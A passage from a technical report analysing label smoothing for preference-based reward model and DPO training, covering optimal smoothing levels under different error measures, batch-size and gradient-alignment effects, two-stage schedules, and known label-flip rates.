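A single annotator can also give more than a yes or no. Liu and colleagues study ordinal feedback, in which annotators choose from a scale such as worse, same and better, with targets of 0, 0.5 and 1. They note that Meta collected four levels of preference strength for Llama 3, then merged the top two and discarded comparisons rated at the lower two.

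Their theory assumes that the graded label for each pair averages to the true preference probability q. In their example, a pair with q = 0.8 could receive a label of 0.5 with probability 0.4 and 1 with probability 0.6 on a three-level scale. The average is 0.8, the same as for a hard label, but the variance is 0.06 instead of 0.16. Smoothed hard labels generally do not meet the theory's assumption, because smoothing shifts their average. For this pair, reducing the variance to 0.06 would require a smoothing level of about 0.19, which would shift the average label from 0.8 to 0.68 (own calculation).

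Under this assumption, Liu and colleagues prove that Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of models can fit random noise, is lowest when the labels are the true probabilities, highest with hard labels, and in between for any graded scale, though the theorem allows ties. Lower complexity gives a tighter bound on the gap between a model's training and test loss. The proof relies on the logistic loss being linear in the label. A hard label is equivalent to a graded label with additional random rounding, which can make it easier for a model to fit noise but never harder.

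To test the theory, they used a reward model with 27 billion parameters as the source of true probabilities. They drew hard, three-level and five-level labels from those probabilities and trained the two small reward models five times on each kind. Accuracy on RewardBench, a separate benchmark for reward models, was as follows:

| Training labels | Llama, 1 billion parameters | Gemma, 2 billion parameters |
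|---|---|---|
| Hard | 76.7% | 82.4% |
| Three levels | 80.2% | 85.8% |
| Five levels | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| Exact probabilities | 81.9% | 87.0% |

Adding a single middle level gave two thirds to three quarters of the gain from exact probabilities. But on held-out comparisons from the training dataset, accuracy was between 93% and 94% for every kind of label, and the differences were about as large as the spread between runs. None of the four conditions used smoothed hard labels, so the experiment did not measure how much of the gain smoothing would have matched.

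A second experiment kept the number of comparisons at 32,768 but replaced a quarter of the decided ones with ties. The test loss fell from 1.04 to 0.33 for Llama and from 6.48 to 0.60 for Gemma. Without ties, both models had a higher loss than a model that always predicts one half, even though they chose the right response more than 92% of the time, so they must have been extremely confident in some of their mistakes. Ties limit such confidence on pairs that really are close, whereas smoothing limits it on all pairs.

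Soft labels can also come from a trained model. In knowledge distillation, a student model learns from the probabilities that a teacher model predicts, and Liu and colleagues apply their theory to this case. The student avoids the randomness of individual labels but inherits the teacher's errors, which again trades variance for bias. If the teacher's errors cancel out on average over repeated training, the student's complexity is no higher than with the original labels. If the teacher has memorised its training labels, it returns those same labels, so the student does not benefit from distillation.

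With human annotators, the benefit depends on whether their grades match real probabilities. In the experiments the grades did match, because a program drew the labels. A person who clicks "slightly better" may mean that 60% of people would agree, or 90%, and a trainer who uses 0.75 as the label in either case introduces a new bias. Liu and colleagues suggest telling annotators that "slightly better" means 75% of the population would prefer that response, but they did not test whether people can judge this.

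## Which smoothing level is best for a single comparison, and how does it depend on the distance measure?

Smoothing lowers variance but adds bias, so the best level depends on how heavily each kind of error counts. Huang and colleagues weigh these errors with a distance measure, which scores how far a gradient estimate lies from the noise-free gradient. Their Theorem 3.1 gives the smoothing level that minimizes the average score for one comparison. Let q be the share of careful annotators who prefer the first response. Under squared error, the best level is 2q(1 − q). Under a measure that accepts only exact matches, it is min(q, 1 − q), the share of careful annotators in the minority. If q is 0.9, the best levels are 0.18 and 0.10, respectively.

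### What the theorem minimises

Take one pair of responses with true preference probability q, and suppose that nobody misrecords a choice. The gradient estimate is (p − t)∇h, where t is the smoothed label, and the noise-free gradient is (p − q)∇h. The difference between them is

error = (q − t)∇h.

The prediction p cancels, so the best level for a given pair stays the same throughout training. The extra denominator p(1 − p) in Huang and colleagues' version of the gradient doesn't change the best level, because it is the same at every smoothing level.

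If the annotator chose the first response, which happens with probability q, the target is 1 − α and misses q by |q + α − 1|. If the annotator chose the second, the target is α and misses q by |q − α|. The theorem scores an error by raising the size of each of its components to a power β and adding the results. (This β has nothing to do with the penalty strength β in DPO.) Both possible errors are multiples of the same vector ∇h, so the average score is a constant times

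q|q + α − 1|^β + (1 − q)|q − α|^β.

The constant depends on ∇h but not on α, so the problem reduces from long gradient vectors to a single number. The best smoothing level therefore depends on the power β to which the distance is raised, but not on the norm used to measure it. The Euclidean distance between the two gradients corresponds to β = 1 and its square to β = 2, so minimising the average distance and minimising the average squared distance give different best smoothing levels.

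To find the minimum, we can assume that q is above one half, because swapping the two responses turns q into 1 − q and leaves α unchanged. The target after the majority's choice equals q when α = 1 − q, and the target after the minority's choice equals q when α = q. If α is below 1 − q, raising it brings both targets closer to q. If α is above q, lowering it does the same. The best level therefore lies between 1 − q and q.

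Inside that range, the two errors are α − (1 − q) after the majority's choice and q − α after the minority's. They always add up to 2q − 1, so any reduction in one increases the other by the same amount. The derivative of the average score is

β[q(α + q − 1)^(β−1) − (1 − q)(q − α)^(β−1)].

For any β above 1, it is negative at α = 1 − q, positive at α = q, and rises all the way between them. It crosses zero exactly once, where

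q(α + q − 1)^(β−1) = (1 − q)(q − α)^(β−1).

This is the condition in the theorem. Huang and colleagues call its solution unique, which is true within the range, but the condition can have another solution outside it. With β = 3 and q = 0.9, the best level is α = 0.3, but α = −0.3 also satisfies the condition, and both errors are twice as large there (own calculation).

### Squared error

With β = 2, the condition is linear in α and gives

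α* = 2q(1 − q).

Squared error is a natural choice because it is the sum of squared bias and variance. Using the formulas for both, and taking ∇h to have length 1, the total is

α²(2q − 1)² + (1 − 2α)²q(1 − q) = (α − α*)² + (2q − 1)²q(1 − q).

The right-hand side shows that the error grows with the square of the distance from the best level, equally fast in both directions. For a pair with q = 0.75, the best level is 0.375 (own calculation):

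| Smoothing level α | Squared bias | Variance | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| 0.1 | 0.0025 | 0.1200 | 0.1225 |
| 0.25 | 0.0156 | 0.0469 | 0.0625 |
| 0.375 | 0.0352 | 0.0117 | 0.0469 |
| 0.5 | 0.0625 | 0 | 0.0625 |

The best smoothing level multiplies the hard-label error by (2q − 1)², which is one quarter here. The multiplier is 0.04 for q = 0.6, 0.64 for q = 0.9, and 0.96 for q = 0.99. Smoothing can therefore reduce the error greatly on contested pairs, but hardly at all on pairs that nearly everyone would judge the same way.

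At q = 0.75, squared bias makes up three quarters of the error that remains at the best smoothing level, and the average target is 0.56 instead of 0.75. This bias is worth accepting for a single step because one annotator's choice is such a poor estimate of q.

The last row of the table shows that a low error on this measure does not make a target useful for training. At α = 0.5, the error is a third of the hard-label error, and it stays below the hard-label error whenever q lies between about 0.15 and 0.85 (own calculation). Yet a model trained at this level learns nothing about people's preferences, because the target is 0.5 whatever the label. The error is low only because 0.5 is closer to 0.75 than a target of 0 or 1 is on average.

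A small error in one gradient is a poor guide to how much the model can learn from the label. At q = 0.6, a single label with the best smoothing has the same squared error as the average of 25 hard labels, 0.0096. But the average favours the response the majority prefers about 85% of the time, compared with 60% for the single label, smoothed or not (own calculation). Huang and colleagues list the difficulty of extending the theorem to larger batches as a limitation.

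### Measures that punish large errors more or less

The theorem's condition has a closed form for every β above 1. Let r be the error after the majority's choice divided by the error after the minority's. At the minimum,

r = ((1 − q)/q)^(1/(β−1)).

The two errors also sum to 2q − 1, and solving for α gives, for q above one half,

α* = (1 − q + qr)/(1 + r).

With β = 2, this gives 2q(1 − q). With β = 3, it simplifies to √(q(1 − q)). As β falls towards 1, r approaches 0 and the best level approaches 1 − q. As β grows, r approaches 1 and the best level approaches one half for any q.

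Absolute error (β = 1) is a boundary case that the theorem doesn't cover, because the condition then has no solution unless q is exactly one half. But between α = 1 − q and α = q, the average absolute error is a straight line with slope 2q − 1, so its minimum is at α = 1 − q.

The table gives the best smoothing level for four degrees of agreement (own calculation).

| Distance measure | q = 0.6 | q = 0.75 | q = 0.9 | q = 0.99 |
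|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match (ℓ0) | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Absolute error (β = 1) | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Squared error (β = 2) | 0.48 | 0.375 | 0.18 | 0.020 |
| Cubed error (β = 3) | 0.490 | 0.433 | 0.30 | 0.099 |
| Tenth power (β = 10) | 0.498 | 0.485 | 0.451 | 0.378 |
| Largest error (β → ∞) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Higher powers require more smoothing because the large errors come from the minority's choices. When q = 0.9 and α = 0.1, the annotator chooses the first response nine times out of ten, and the target of 0.9 is exactly right. The tenth time, the target is 0.1, an error of 0.8. Raising α to 0.3 reduces that rare error to 0.6 but introduces an error of 0.2 in the nine common cases.

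This exchange raises the average absolute error from 0.08 to 0.24 but lowers the average cubed error from 0.051 to 0.029, because cubing makes the frequent misses of 0.2 almost negligible next to the rare miss of 0.8. With a very high power, only the largest possible miss matters, and it is smallest when both misses are equal, at α = 0.5 (own calculation).

The last column shows an extreme case. When 99% of careful annotators agree on a pair, the best smoothing level under the tenth power is 0.378, which discards most of a label that almost certainly records the majority's preference. The theorem allows this because it takes the distance measure as given. The measure has to be chosen on other grounds, such as evidence about which gradient errors damage the trained model.

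### Counting only exact matches

The second part of the theorem uses a measure that scores 0 if the estimate equals the noise-free gradient and 1 if it differs at all. When q is above one half, the estimate with α = 1 − q matches whenever the annotator sides with the majority, so the average score is 1 − q. With α = q, it matches whenever the annotator sides with the minority, so the average score is q. With any other level, it never matches, so the score is always 1. The best level is therefore 1 − q, or min(q, 1 − q) when q can be on either side of one half. The published proof has equals signs in this step where it needs not-equal signs, but the conclusion is right.

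This measure penalizes every miss equally, however small. At q = 0.9, α = 0.10 scores 0.1, but α = 0.11 scores 1, the same as a hard label. By this standard, a trainer who estimated q as 0.89 would get no benefit from smoothing. Absolute error leads to the same recommended α but rises only gradually as α moves away from it. According to calculations done for this report, the same is true of absolute error raised to any power between 0 and 1. These measures give a stronger reason for using min(q, 1 − q) than exact matching does.

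Experiments also give some support for the lighter level. Huang and colleagues tested two smoothing rules in logistic regression, α = min(q, 1 − q) and the heavier α = 2q(1 − q). The lighter rule gave the lower average test loss and also beat hard labels, in set-ups with 20, 200 and 500 input dimensions and 50 or 1,000 training examples. The team therefore preferred min(q, 1 − q) as the basis of its own method.

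The level 2q(1 − q) gives the most accurate gradient for each comparison by squared error, yet it produced worse models than a level with less bias and more variance. *Enhancing Language Model Alignment* offers no theory that connects either distance measure to the test loss. *An Investigation of how Label Smoothing Affects Generalization* (2020) started from the trained model instead. It treated label smoothing as regularisation and derived an optimal level from a trade-off between estimation and regularisation, aiming to predict which level performs best.

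### The chance that a second annotator would disagree

In both cases, the smoothing level that makes the target equal to q is the probability that a second careful annotator would disagree with the first one's recorded choice. This probability is 1 − q if the recorded choice agrees with the majority and q if it agrees with the minority.

The theorem requires one level for both cases, so the best level is a typical value of this disagreement probability. For q = 0.75, the probability is 0.25 three quarters of the time and 0.75 one quarter of the time. The best level is then the average (0.375) under squared error, the median (0.25) under absolute error, the most common value (also 0.25) under exact matching, and the midpoint between the two values (0.5) under the largest-error measure (own calculation).

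Under squared error, the best smoothing level is therefore the rate at which two careful annotators disagree, 2q(1 − q). A trainer could measure this rate directly on pairs that are all equally contested, without working out q.

### If q is known, why smooth at all?

Every formula for the best level contains q. A trainer who knew q could use it as the training target, and the gradient would then be (p − q)∇h, which is the noise-free gradient. The error would be zero under every distance measure, whereas the best smoothing level at q = 0.9 removes 36% of the squared error. Theorem 3.1 gives the best target only among smoothed hard labels with α fixed before the label is observed.

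Huang and colleagues say that q is usually inaccessible and hard to estimate, and they use the theorem to motivate a method that estimates confidence from the model's predictions. They did have access to q in their logistic-regression test, but they compared two partial uses of q with no use of it and did not include q itself as a target. That target would have been a demanding benchmark, because a model trained to convergence on it would have recovered the true parameters exactly (own reasoning). All three set-ups had more training examples than dimensions, so only the true parameters give the right probability on every example.

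Research on knowledge distillation supports using q directly. *SGD-Based Knowledge Distillation with Bayesian Teachers* (2026) proves that when the targets are the true class probabilities, predicting those probabilities minimizes cross-entropy loss, which generalizes the logistic loss. According to *Two mathematical models of knowledge distillation* (2026), earlier work showed that the training loss also has lower variance with these targets than with ordinary labels, and that this reduction carries over to the student model. *Same Target, Different Basins* (2026) compares training on the full distribution of annotators' votes with training on one label sampled from those votes at each pass through the data. Both methods have the same objective on average, but sampling adds noise from annotator disagreement to the gradient.

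Some developers already have several votes per pair and use the vote shares, which only estimate q, as targets. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) trains reward models to reproduce the observed share of annotators who preferred each response. It allows any proper loss, one that is lowest on average when the prediction equals the true probability. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) converts votes from four datasets into soft labels. In MultiPref, one of the four, "clearly better" and "slightly better" each count as a full vote, and a tie counts as half a vote for each response.

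Even a rough estimate of q can be a better training target than a smoothed label. If the trainer uses a guess g as the target, the squared error is (g − q)². For q above one half, this is smaller than the error at the best smoothing level whenever g is within (2q − 1)√(q(1 − q)) of q. This margin is about 0.10 at q = 0.6, 0.22 at q = 0.75, 0.24 at q = 0.9 and 0.10 at q = 0.99. For example, if q is 0.75 but the trainer believes it is 0.6, training on a target of 0.6 gives an error of 0.0225, while smoothing at the level computed from the correct q gives 0.0469 (own calculation).

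The closeness of the probabilities to q is what matters here. *A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation* (2026) similarly concludes that the best teacher is the classifier whose probabilities are closest to the true ones, which is not necessarily the most accurate classifier.

Smoothing is so easily outperformed because a smoothed label is a weighted average of one annotator's choice and a guess that opinion is evenly split. The theorem gives good weights, but the guess stays at ½ even for a pair where q is 0.9.

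That guess is reasonable in one situation, when a trainer knows how divided annotators are but not which response they favour. Suppose 90% are known to agree on a certain kind of pair, and the two directions are equally likely beforehand. Then q is either 0.9 or 0.1. Once an annotator has chosen the first response, the probability that q = 0.9 rises to 0.9, and the expected value of q is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. This is the smoothed target for α = 0.18, the theorem's optimal level under squared error. Given only this knowledge, it has the lowest average squared error of any target (own calculation).

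The objection therefore rules out using the theorem to choose the smoothing level for someone who knows q, but not for someone who knows only the level of agreement. Knowing only the level of agreement is plausible at the start of training. It becomes less plausible as the model learns from similar pairs which response people tend to prefer, because its prediction then contains information about the direction of the preference.

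### Distances between label distributions

Smoothing schemes can also be compared by how far they move the labels, without computing any gradients. *Aligning Crowd Feedback via Distributional Preference Reward modelling* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measures this with optimal transport, which multiplies the amount of probability moved to turn one distribution into another by the distance it moves.

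Their reward model sorts responses into six categories, each with a fixed reward. For example, a helpful, harmless response has a reward of 1, a neutrally helpful, harmless one 0.5, and an unhelpful, harmful one −3. The distance between two categories is the difference between their rewards. The lemma is that their targeted scheme, which moves weight only to the next most likely category, has a lower transport cost than ordinary smoothing with the same weight.

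For a response that everyone considers helpful and harmless, ordinary smoothing at a setting of 0.1 moves a sixtieth of the weight to each of the other five categories, which gives a total distance of 0.183. Moving all of that weight to "neutrally helpful and harmless" instead reduces the distance to 0.042 (own calculation).

The proof assumes that the next most likely category is also the closest in reward. This is true in the example, but not always. If the weight went to "unhelpful and harmful", the distance would be 0.333, and ordinary smoothing would be better. The lemma can be relied on only when the likely alternatives to a label are also similar to it in reward.

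With two categories, as in a preference comparison, the two schemes coincide and the transport cost is proportional to α, so the best smoothing level by this measure is always zero. We can use the lemma to compare ways of spreading a given amount of weight, but not to justify moving any. Measuring distance from the original label assumes that label is correct, which leaves no variance for smoothing to reduce.

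A criterion based on gradients can have the same gap. *PORT* (2026) assigns weights to the tokens of a response to minimise the length of the gradient bias that noisy labels cause. Without flip noise, hard labels have no such bias, so choosing a smoothing level by this criterion would again give α = 0.

The best level changes if the transport cost is measured from the true preference distribution instead of the recorded label. With two categories at distance 1, the cost of turning a smoothed label t into q is |t − q|. Averaged over the annotator's possible choices, this is the absolute error from Theorem 3.1, and the best level is 1 − q for q above one half. Using the KL divergence of the smoothed label from the true distribution instead gives 2q(1 − q), the same level as squared gradient error (own calculation). For a single comparison, the best level depends on whether the distance is measured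 from q or from the recorded choice, and on how steeply the measure penalises cases where the annotator sided with the minority. Whether the distance is between gradients or between labels makes little difference.

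## Does the best level stay the same over a batch and a whole training run?

The best level under squared error, 2q(1 − q), applies to a single comparison, but trainers rarely update a model on just one. They usually average the gradients over a batch at each step, and a training run takes hundreds or thousands of steps. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem is "difficult to generalize to larger batch sizes".

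With one comparison, the vector ∇h drops out of the proof. A batch of B comparisons has B different vectors and 2^B possible sets of labels, and the best level depends on the angles between the vectors. Under squared error, we can still solve two extreme cases exactly. Both assume that annotators never record a choice backwards, since flips would add another bias.

### Gradients that share a direction

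Suppose that all B comparisons have the same q and the same ∇h, of length 1. Averaging B independent labels divides the variance by B. It does nothing to the bias, because every comparison has the same one. Writing v for q(1 − q), so that (2q − 1)² = 1 − 4v, the squared error of the batch gradient is

α²(1 − 4v) + (1 − 2α)²v/B.

Setting the derivative to zero gives the best level:

α* = 2v / [B(1 − 4v) + 4v].

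With B = 1 the denominator is 1 and the result is 2q(1 − q), as before. In large batches the best level falls roughly in proportion to 1/B (own calculation):

| True probability q | B = 1 | B = 16 | B = 64 | B = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.48 | 0.30 | 0.136 | 0.043 |
| 0.75 | 0.375 | 0.079 | 0.022 | 0.006 |
| 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.017 | 0.004 | 0.001 |

Smoothing also helps less as the batch grows. At q = 0.75, the best level removes 75% of the squared error for a single comparison, 16% for a batch of 16 and about 1% for a batch of 256. Keeping α = 0.1 at every batch size gives a lower error than hard labels in batches of fewer than 27 comparisons and a higher error in batches of more than 27. With 256 comparisons, the error is four times as large as with hard labels (own calculation).

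The smoothing level most likely to give an exact match changes even more abruptly. For one comparison with q = 0.75, it is α = 0.25. In a batch of 16 such comparisons, it is zero, because the most likely outcome is that exactly 12 annotators side with the majority, and the hard labels then average 0.75 without smoothing (own calculation).

### Gradients that point in unrelated directions

At the other extreme, the vectors ∇h are all at right angles to each other. The squared length of the average error is then the sum of the individual squared errors divided by B². Squared bias and variance both fall by a factor of B, so their ratio and the best level stay the same. If q differs between comparisons, the best common level is the average of 2q(1 − q), weighted by the squared length of ∇h (own calculation).

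A larger batch doesn't help here because each comparison changes the model in a direction that no other comparison affects, so only one label in the batch gives information about that direction.

To cover the cases in between, order each pair so that most careful annotators prefer the first response, and let c be the average cosine between the vectors ∇h of two different comparisons. A cosine is 1 for vectors with the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles. If q and the length of ∇h are the same throughout, the formula for shared directions still holds once we replace B with

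M = 1 + (B − 1)c.

M is the number of comparisons, including itself, whose bias effectively adds up with that of a given comparison. For q = 0.75 the best levels are as follows (own calculation):

| Average cosine c | B = 16 | B = 256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| 0.001 | 0.374 | 0.353 |
| 0.01 | 0.361 | 0.229 |
| 0.1 | 0.273 | 0.051 |
| 1 | 0.079 | 0.006 |

An average cosine of 0.01 lowers the best level by more than a third in a batch of 256, but its effect is negligible in a batch of 16.

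The best level can also differ between parts of the same gradient. Chatterjee and Zielinski (2022), in *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning*, give a toy dataset of four examples in which half of each squared gradient lies in a direction common to all four and half in a direction unique to that example. Applied to four comparisons with q = 0.75, the best level is 0.21 for the common part and 0.375 for the individual parts, while 0.27 gives the smallest total error (own calculation). Chatterjee and Zielinski argue that networks generalise to new examples through the common part, because a direction that many training examples support doesn't depend on any one of them. If they are right, the level with the smallest total error smooths too heavily in the part of the gradient that matters most for generalisation.

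### How aligned are gradients in practice?

Chatterjee and Zielinski measured alignment in a ResNet-50 image classifier trained on ImageNet. Their measure has the same form as M. It equals 1 if all gradients are at right angles to each other, and the sample size if they are identical. On a sample of 50,000 images, the measure started near 1, peaked at about 40 within the first few passes through the data, stayed around 20 while most of the learning happened, and ended near 1 again. A value of 20 corresponds to an average cosine of 0.0004 if the gradients are equally long (own calculation).

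For language models, the gradient noise scale provides indirect evidence. It is the variance of a single example's gradient divided by the squared length of the average gradient. A noise scale of N examples implies an average cosine of about 1/(1 + N) between two examples' gradients, again if the gradients have equal length. *OpenGNS* (Aach, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured the noise scale while training language models with 22 million to 1 billion parameters on web text. The noise scale rose as the loss fell and reached up to a million tokens.

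If preference training behaved the same way and each comparison contained 1,000 tokens, the noise scale would be about 1,000 comparisons and the average cosine about 0.001, which would barely affect the best level even in a batch of 256. But Aach and colleagues also found that the measured noise scale could vary almost tenfold with the learning rate. A noise scale ten times smaller would raise the cosine to about 0.01, where batch size starts to affect the best level.

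*When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) comes closer to preference training. It studied PPO, a reinforcement learning method that trains a language model (the actor) alongside a second model (the critic) that predicts rewards. The length of the batch gradient should fall as B^(−0.5), where B is the batch size, if unrelated noise dominates, and stay constant if all examples share a direction. Between batches of 256 and 2,048, the actor's gradient fell as B^(−0.47), close to pure noise, while the critic's stayed nearly flat. DPO trains a language model, as the actor's loss does, whereas a reward model outputs a score, as the critic does. Reward models may therefore have more closely aligned gradients than DPO. This is only a hint, because the critic's gradient was also much noisier and the critic learns from a different loss than a reward model does.

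How closely gradients align probably depends on what the comparisons are about. *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* (2026) applied DPO to two objectives in succession on Anthropic's HH-RLHF dialogues and found that their gradients were almost at right angles. Biases may therefore not accumulate across comparisons that test different qualities, even if they do across comparisons that test the same quality. Similar wording is a poor guide to alignment, since *GradientSpace* (2025) found that text similarity did not predict gradient similarity in Llama 2-7B across 500 sentence pairs.

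All these studies measured gradients of the loss, which can make the biases look less aligned than they are. The loss gradient contains the factor p − z, whose sign depends on the annotator's choice. At the start of DPO training, these random signs multiply the expected cosine by (2q − 1)², which is one quarter at q = 0.75 (own calculation). Late in training, the loss gradients must average almost zero because the model has stopped improving, but the vectors ∇h need not.

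Measuring ∇h directly on preference data could settle the question. Computing the average cosine requires only the length of each vector and the length of their average. *Normalization Layer Per-Example Gradients are Sufficient to Predict Gradient Noise Scale* (2024) recorded the length of each example's gradient in every layer of a language model with 111 million parameters, so the measurement is practical at least on small models.

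### From one step to a whole run

Bias moves the point where training ends, while variance mainly scatters the model around that point. Small steps reduce the scatter by averaging out label noise over the run, much as a larger batch does.

The error floor in Zhu and colleagues' bound is squared bias plus ηL times variance, where η is the step size. For comparisons that share q and ∇h, the batch formula gives the smoothing level that minimises this floor, with B/(ηL) in place of B. If ηL = 0.01, the best level for training on one comparison at a time is therefore the one the original formula gives for a batch of 100, which is about 0.015 at q = 0.75 (own calculation).

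Xu, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Understanding Label Smoothing*, reached a more favourable conclusion. They gave the recorded label a weight of 1 − θ and a second label a weight of θ. In ordinary smoothing, the second label is an even split, so α = θ/2 with two classes. They wrote σ² for the variance of the hard-label gradient and δσ² for the average squared distance between the gradient from the second label alone and the true gradient. They called δσ² a variance, but it also includes bias.

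With θ = 1/(1 + δ) and η = 1/L, they proved that the squared length of the true gradient, averaged over T steps, is at most

2F₀/(ηT) + 2δσ²,

where F₀ is the initial loss. For a single preference comparison, their θ works out to α = 2q(1 − q), the best level under squared error (own calculation).

By the theorem, if the second label is good enough that δσ² is at most ε²/4, training needs on the order of 1/ε² examples, instead of 1/ε⁴, to reach a gradient of length ε. If δσ² is larger, the bound never falls as low as ε², however long training continues.

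In DPO with ordinary smoothing, this speed-up gives no benefit. At the start of training, the model predicts one half for every pair, so the gradient from an even-split label is zero and δσ² equals the squared length of the true gradient. If δσ² is at most ε²/4, the true gradient is therefore already shorter than ε before training begins (own calculation). A second label from a good teacher model would avoid this problem, because the gradient from that label is not zero at the start.

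Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Alternating Training-based Label Smoothing Enhances Prompt Generalization*, restate the error floor as (1 − θ + θδ)σ², with δ written as κ. This is linear in θ, so it is lowest either with no smoothing or with θ = 1, which discards the recorded label, and the bound alone can't justify a level in between.

### Switching smoothing off late in training

If smoothing helps early and its bias hurts late, a trainer could use it only at first. Xu and colleagues proposed a two-stage method that trains on smoothed labels with large steps, then on hard labels with smaller steps. They also assumed that a small gradient implies a nearly optimal loss. When δ is below 1 but too large for smoothing alone to reach the target, the two-stage method needs on the order of δ/ε⁴ examples, compared with 1/ε⁴ for hard labels.

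For a preference comparison with q = 0.75, δ is one third. At q = 0.9 it is 1.8, and in theory hard labels are then better throughout (own calculation). The two-stage guarantee has the same weakness in DPO as the earlier theorem. Under Xu and colleagues' assumptions, DPO's starting loss is already closer to the optimum than the proof guarantees after the first stage (own calculation). These guarantees are upper bounds, so the method could still work in practice.

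Switching to hard labels partway through training did work on images. Xu and colleagues trained ResNet-18 classifiers on photographs of dog breeds, photographs of bird species and CIFAR-100, with five runs per setting. They tried making the switch at several different epochs (passes through the data). The table gives the share of test images whose top prediction was correct.

| Dataset | Hard labels | Smoothing throughout | Best two-stage result | Last smoothed epoch |
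|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Dogs | 82.3% | 82.8% | 83.9% | 40 of 90 |
| CUB-2011 birds | 75.3% | 77.0% | 77.6% | 50 of 90 |
| CIFAR-100 | 76.9% | 77.8% | 78.0% | 180 of 200 |

Accuracy rose as soon as training switched to hard labels, as we would expect if the bias had been limiting accuracy. The timing of the switch made little difference on dogs and birds, although switching after epoch 20 on birds gave 76.6% accuracy, slightly below smoothing throughout. Smoothing throughout also gave lower top-five accuracy than hard labels on both datasets, and the two-stage method reversed that drop for most switching times.

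The gains are probably somewhat inflated, because the table reports the best of several switching times, chosen by test accuracy. On CIFAR-100, the gap between the two-stage method and smoothing throughout was about the size of the spread between runs. The results also don't transfer easily to preference data. The image classifiers were trained on each label 90 or 200 times, whereas Huang and colleagues trained their two language models for one and two passes. In a single pass, switching halfway would give half of the comparisons smoothed labels and the other half hard ones.

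On CIFAR-100, Xu and colleagues also replaced the even split with predictions from a pretrained network. Accuracy rose from 77.8% to 78.1% with smoothing throughout training, and the best two-stage result rose from 78.0% to 78.6%. Both gains are in the direction their theory predicts when the second label is closer to the truth, but the first is within the spread between runs.

Chen and colleagues alternated between hard and smoothed labels instead of switching once. They worked on prompt tuning, which adapts an image-and-text model by adjusting a few vectors in its text input while the rest stays fixed. Constant smoothing slightly lowered accuracy on classes the model had not seen during tuning. Accuracy on those classes rose when they used hard labels for several passes and smoothed labels for the next, then repeated the cycle. Their bound is lower for alternation than for constant smoothing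 only when δ is above 1, and in that case it is lowest for hard labels alone. It therefore doesn't explain why alternation also beat hard labels.

### Smoothing also changes the route and the destination

Smoothing can speed up training for a reason unrelated to label noise. *Cross Entropy versus Label Smoothing* (2024) shows, in a simplified model of a classifier, that the smoothed loss has a lower condition number at its minimum. The condition number is the ratio of the steepest curvature to the shallowest, and gradient descent converges faster when this ratio is low.

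For intuition, consider the logistic loss, whose curvature in the margin is p(1 − p). This approaches zero when annotators are unanimous and hard labels push p towards 1. With α = 0.1, p settles at 0.9, where the curvature is still 0.09 (own calculation). The model converges sooner, but to a margin of 2.20 instead of a larger one.

Smoothing can change which features a model relies on at the minimum of the loss, as well as the size of its margins. *For Better or For Worse?* (2024) studies linear classifiers that can use two groups of features, one of which varies much less than the other among examples of the same class. Under its assumptions, every model that minimises the smoothed loss puts little weight on the more variable features. Smoothing penalises margins that are too large as well as too small, so features that give every example about the same margin fit the target better. A reward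 model could therefore favour a trait that gives preferred responses a small, steady advantage, rather than one that matters a great deal in some comparisons and little in others. Taking smaller gradient steps would not remove this effect, because it is a property of the minimum.

### A test with known probabilities

In the logistic regression experiment by Huang and colleagues, the lighter rule, min(q, 1 − q), produced better models than the heavier rule, 2q(1 − q), even though the heavier one minimises the squared error of each gradient. They drew the inputs from a normal distribution and used three set-ups: 20 dimensions with 50 training examples and 100 passes through the data, 200 dimensions with 1,000 examples and 20 passes, and 500 dimensions with 1,000 examples and 50 passes. They chose these ratios of dimensions to examples because language models also have many parameters relative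 to their preference data.

Alignment may explain the result. In logistic regression, ∇h is the input vector. If we orient each input towards its more likely label, the inputs all lean slightly towards the true parameter vector, and the average cosine between two inputs is about 0.64 divided by the number of dimensions. Over the whole training set, M is 2.6, 4.2 and 2.3 in the three set-ups. If every q were 0.75, the best levels for the full training gradient would be 0.27, 0.21 and 0.28, which are close to the lighter rule's 0.25 and well below the heavier rule's 0.375 (own calculation). This is only a rough check because the true probabilities varied between examples, but it suggests that the heavier rule lost because it doesn't account for the bias that examples share.

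The two rules also train the model toward different predictions. If the model can fit each example freely, a true probability of 0.75 becomes 0.625 under the lighter rule and 0.56 under the heavier one, which raises the expected test loss by 0.035 and 0.076, respectively, above the lowest possible value. With unlimited data, hard labels would add no loss (own calculation), so smoothing can do better only because data are scarce. With two to five examples per dimension, a model trained on hard labels can fit noise in the labels and become too confident, and smoothing offsets this by pulling its predictions toward 0.5. A theorem about the error of one gradient does not measure this benefit, which depends on the finished model.

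The experiment also favors smoothing more than ordinary training would. Both rules used the true q, so the smoothed labels gave information about how divided annotators were on each example. A single fixed level lacks that information, and Huang and colleagues did not include one in this comparison.

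## If some labels are flipped by mistake, should smoothing be positive or negative?

The batch formulas so far apply only when annotators never flip a label by mistake. When some labels are flipped, the better sign for the smoothing level depends mainly on how much data the trainer averages over. A negative level cancels the average effect of flips but makes each gradient noisier, so it works better when many comparisons inform the same estimate. A positive level adds to the average error but can still give better results when data are scarce or the model is likely to memorise wrong labels.

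### Three ways to use a known flip rate

Suppose a trainer knows that annotators record the opposite of their choice with probability ε. Conservative DPO (cDPO) sets α = ε, so a flip rate of 20% gives targets of 0.8 and 0.2. Smoothing has the same average effect as extra flipping, so it moves the average target further from the true preference probability q.

Chowdhury and colleagues proposed a loss that moves the average back to q, in a method they call robust DPO (rDPO). They adapted it from work on binary classification by Natarajan and colleagues, *Learning with Noisy Labels* (2013). Let L be the logistic loss if the recorded winner really won, and L′ the loss if the other response won. The new loss is

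rDPO loss = [(1 − ε)L − εL′] / (1 − 2ε).

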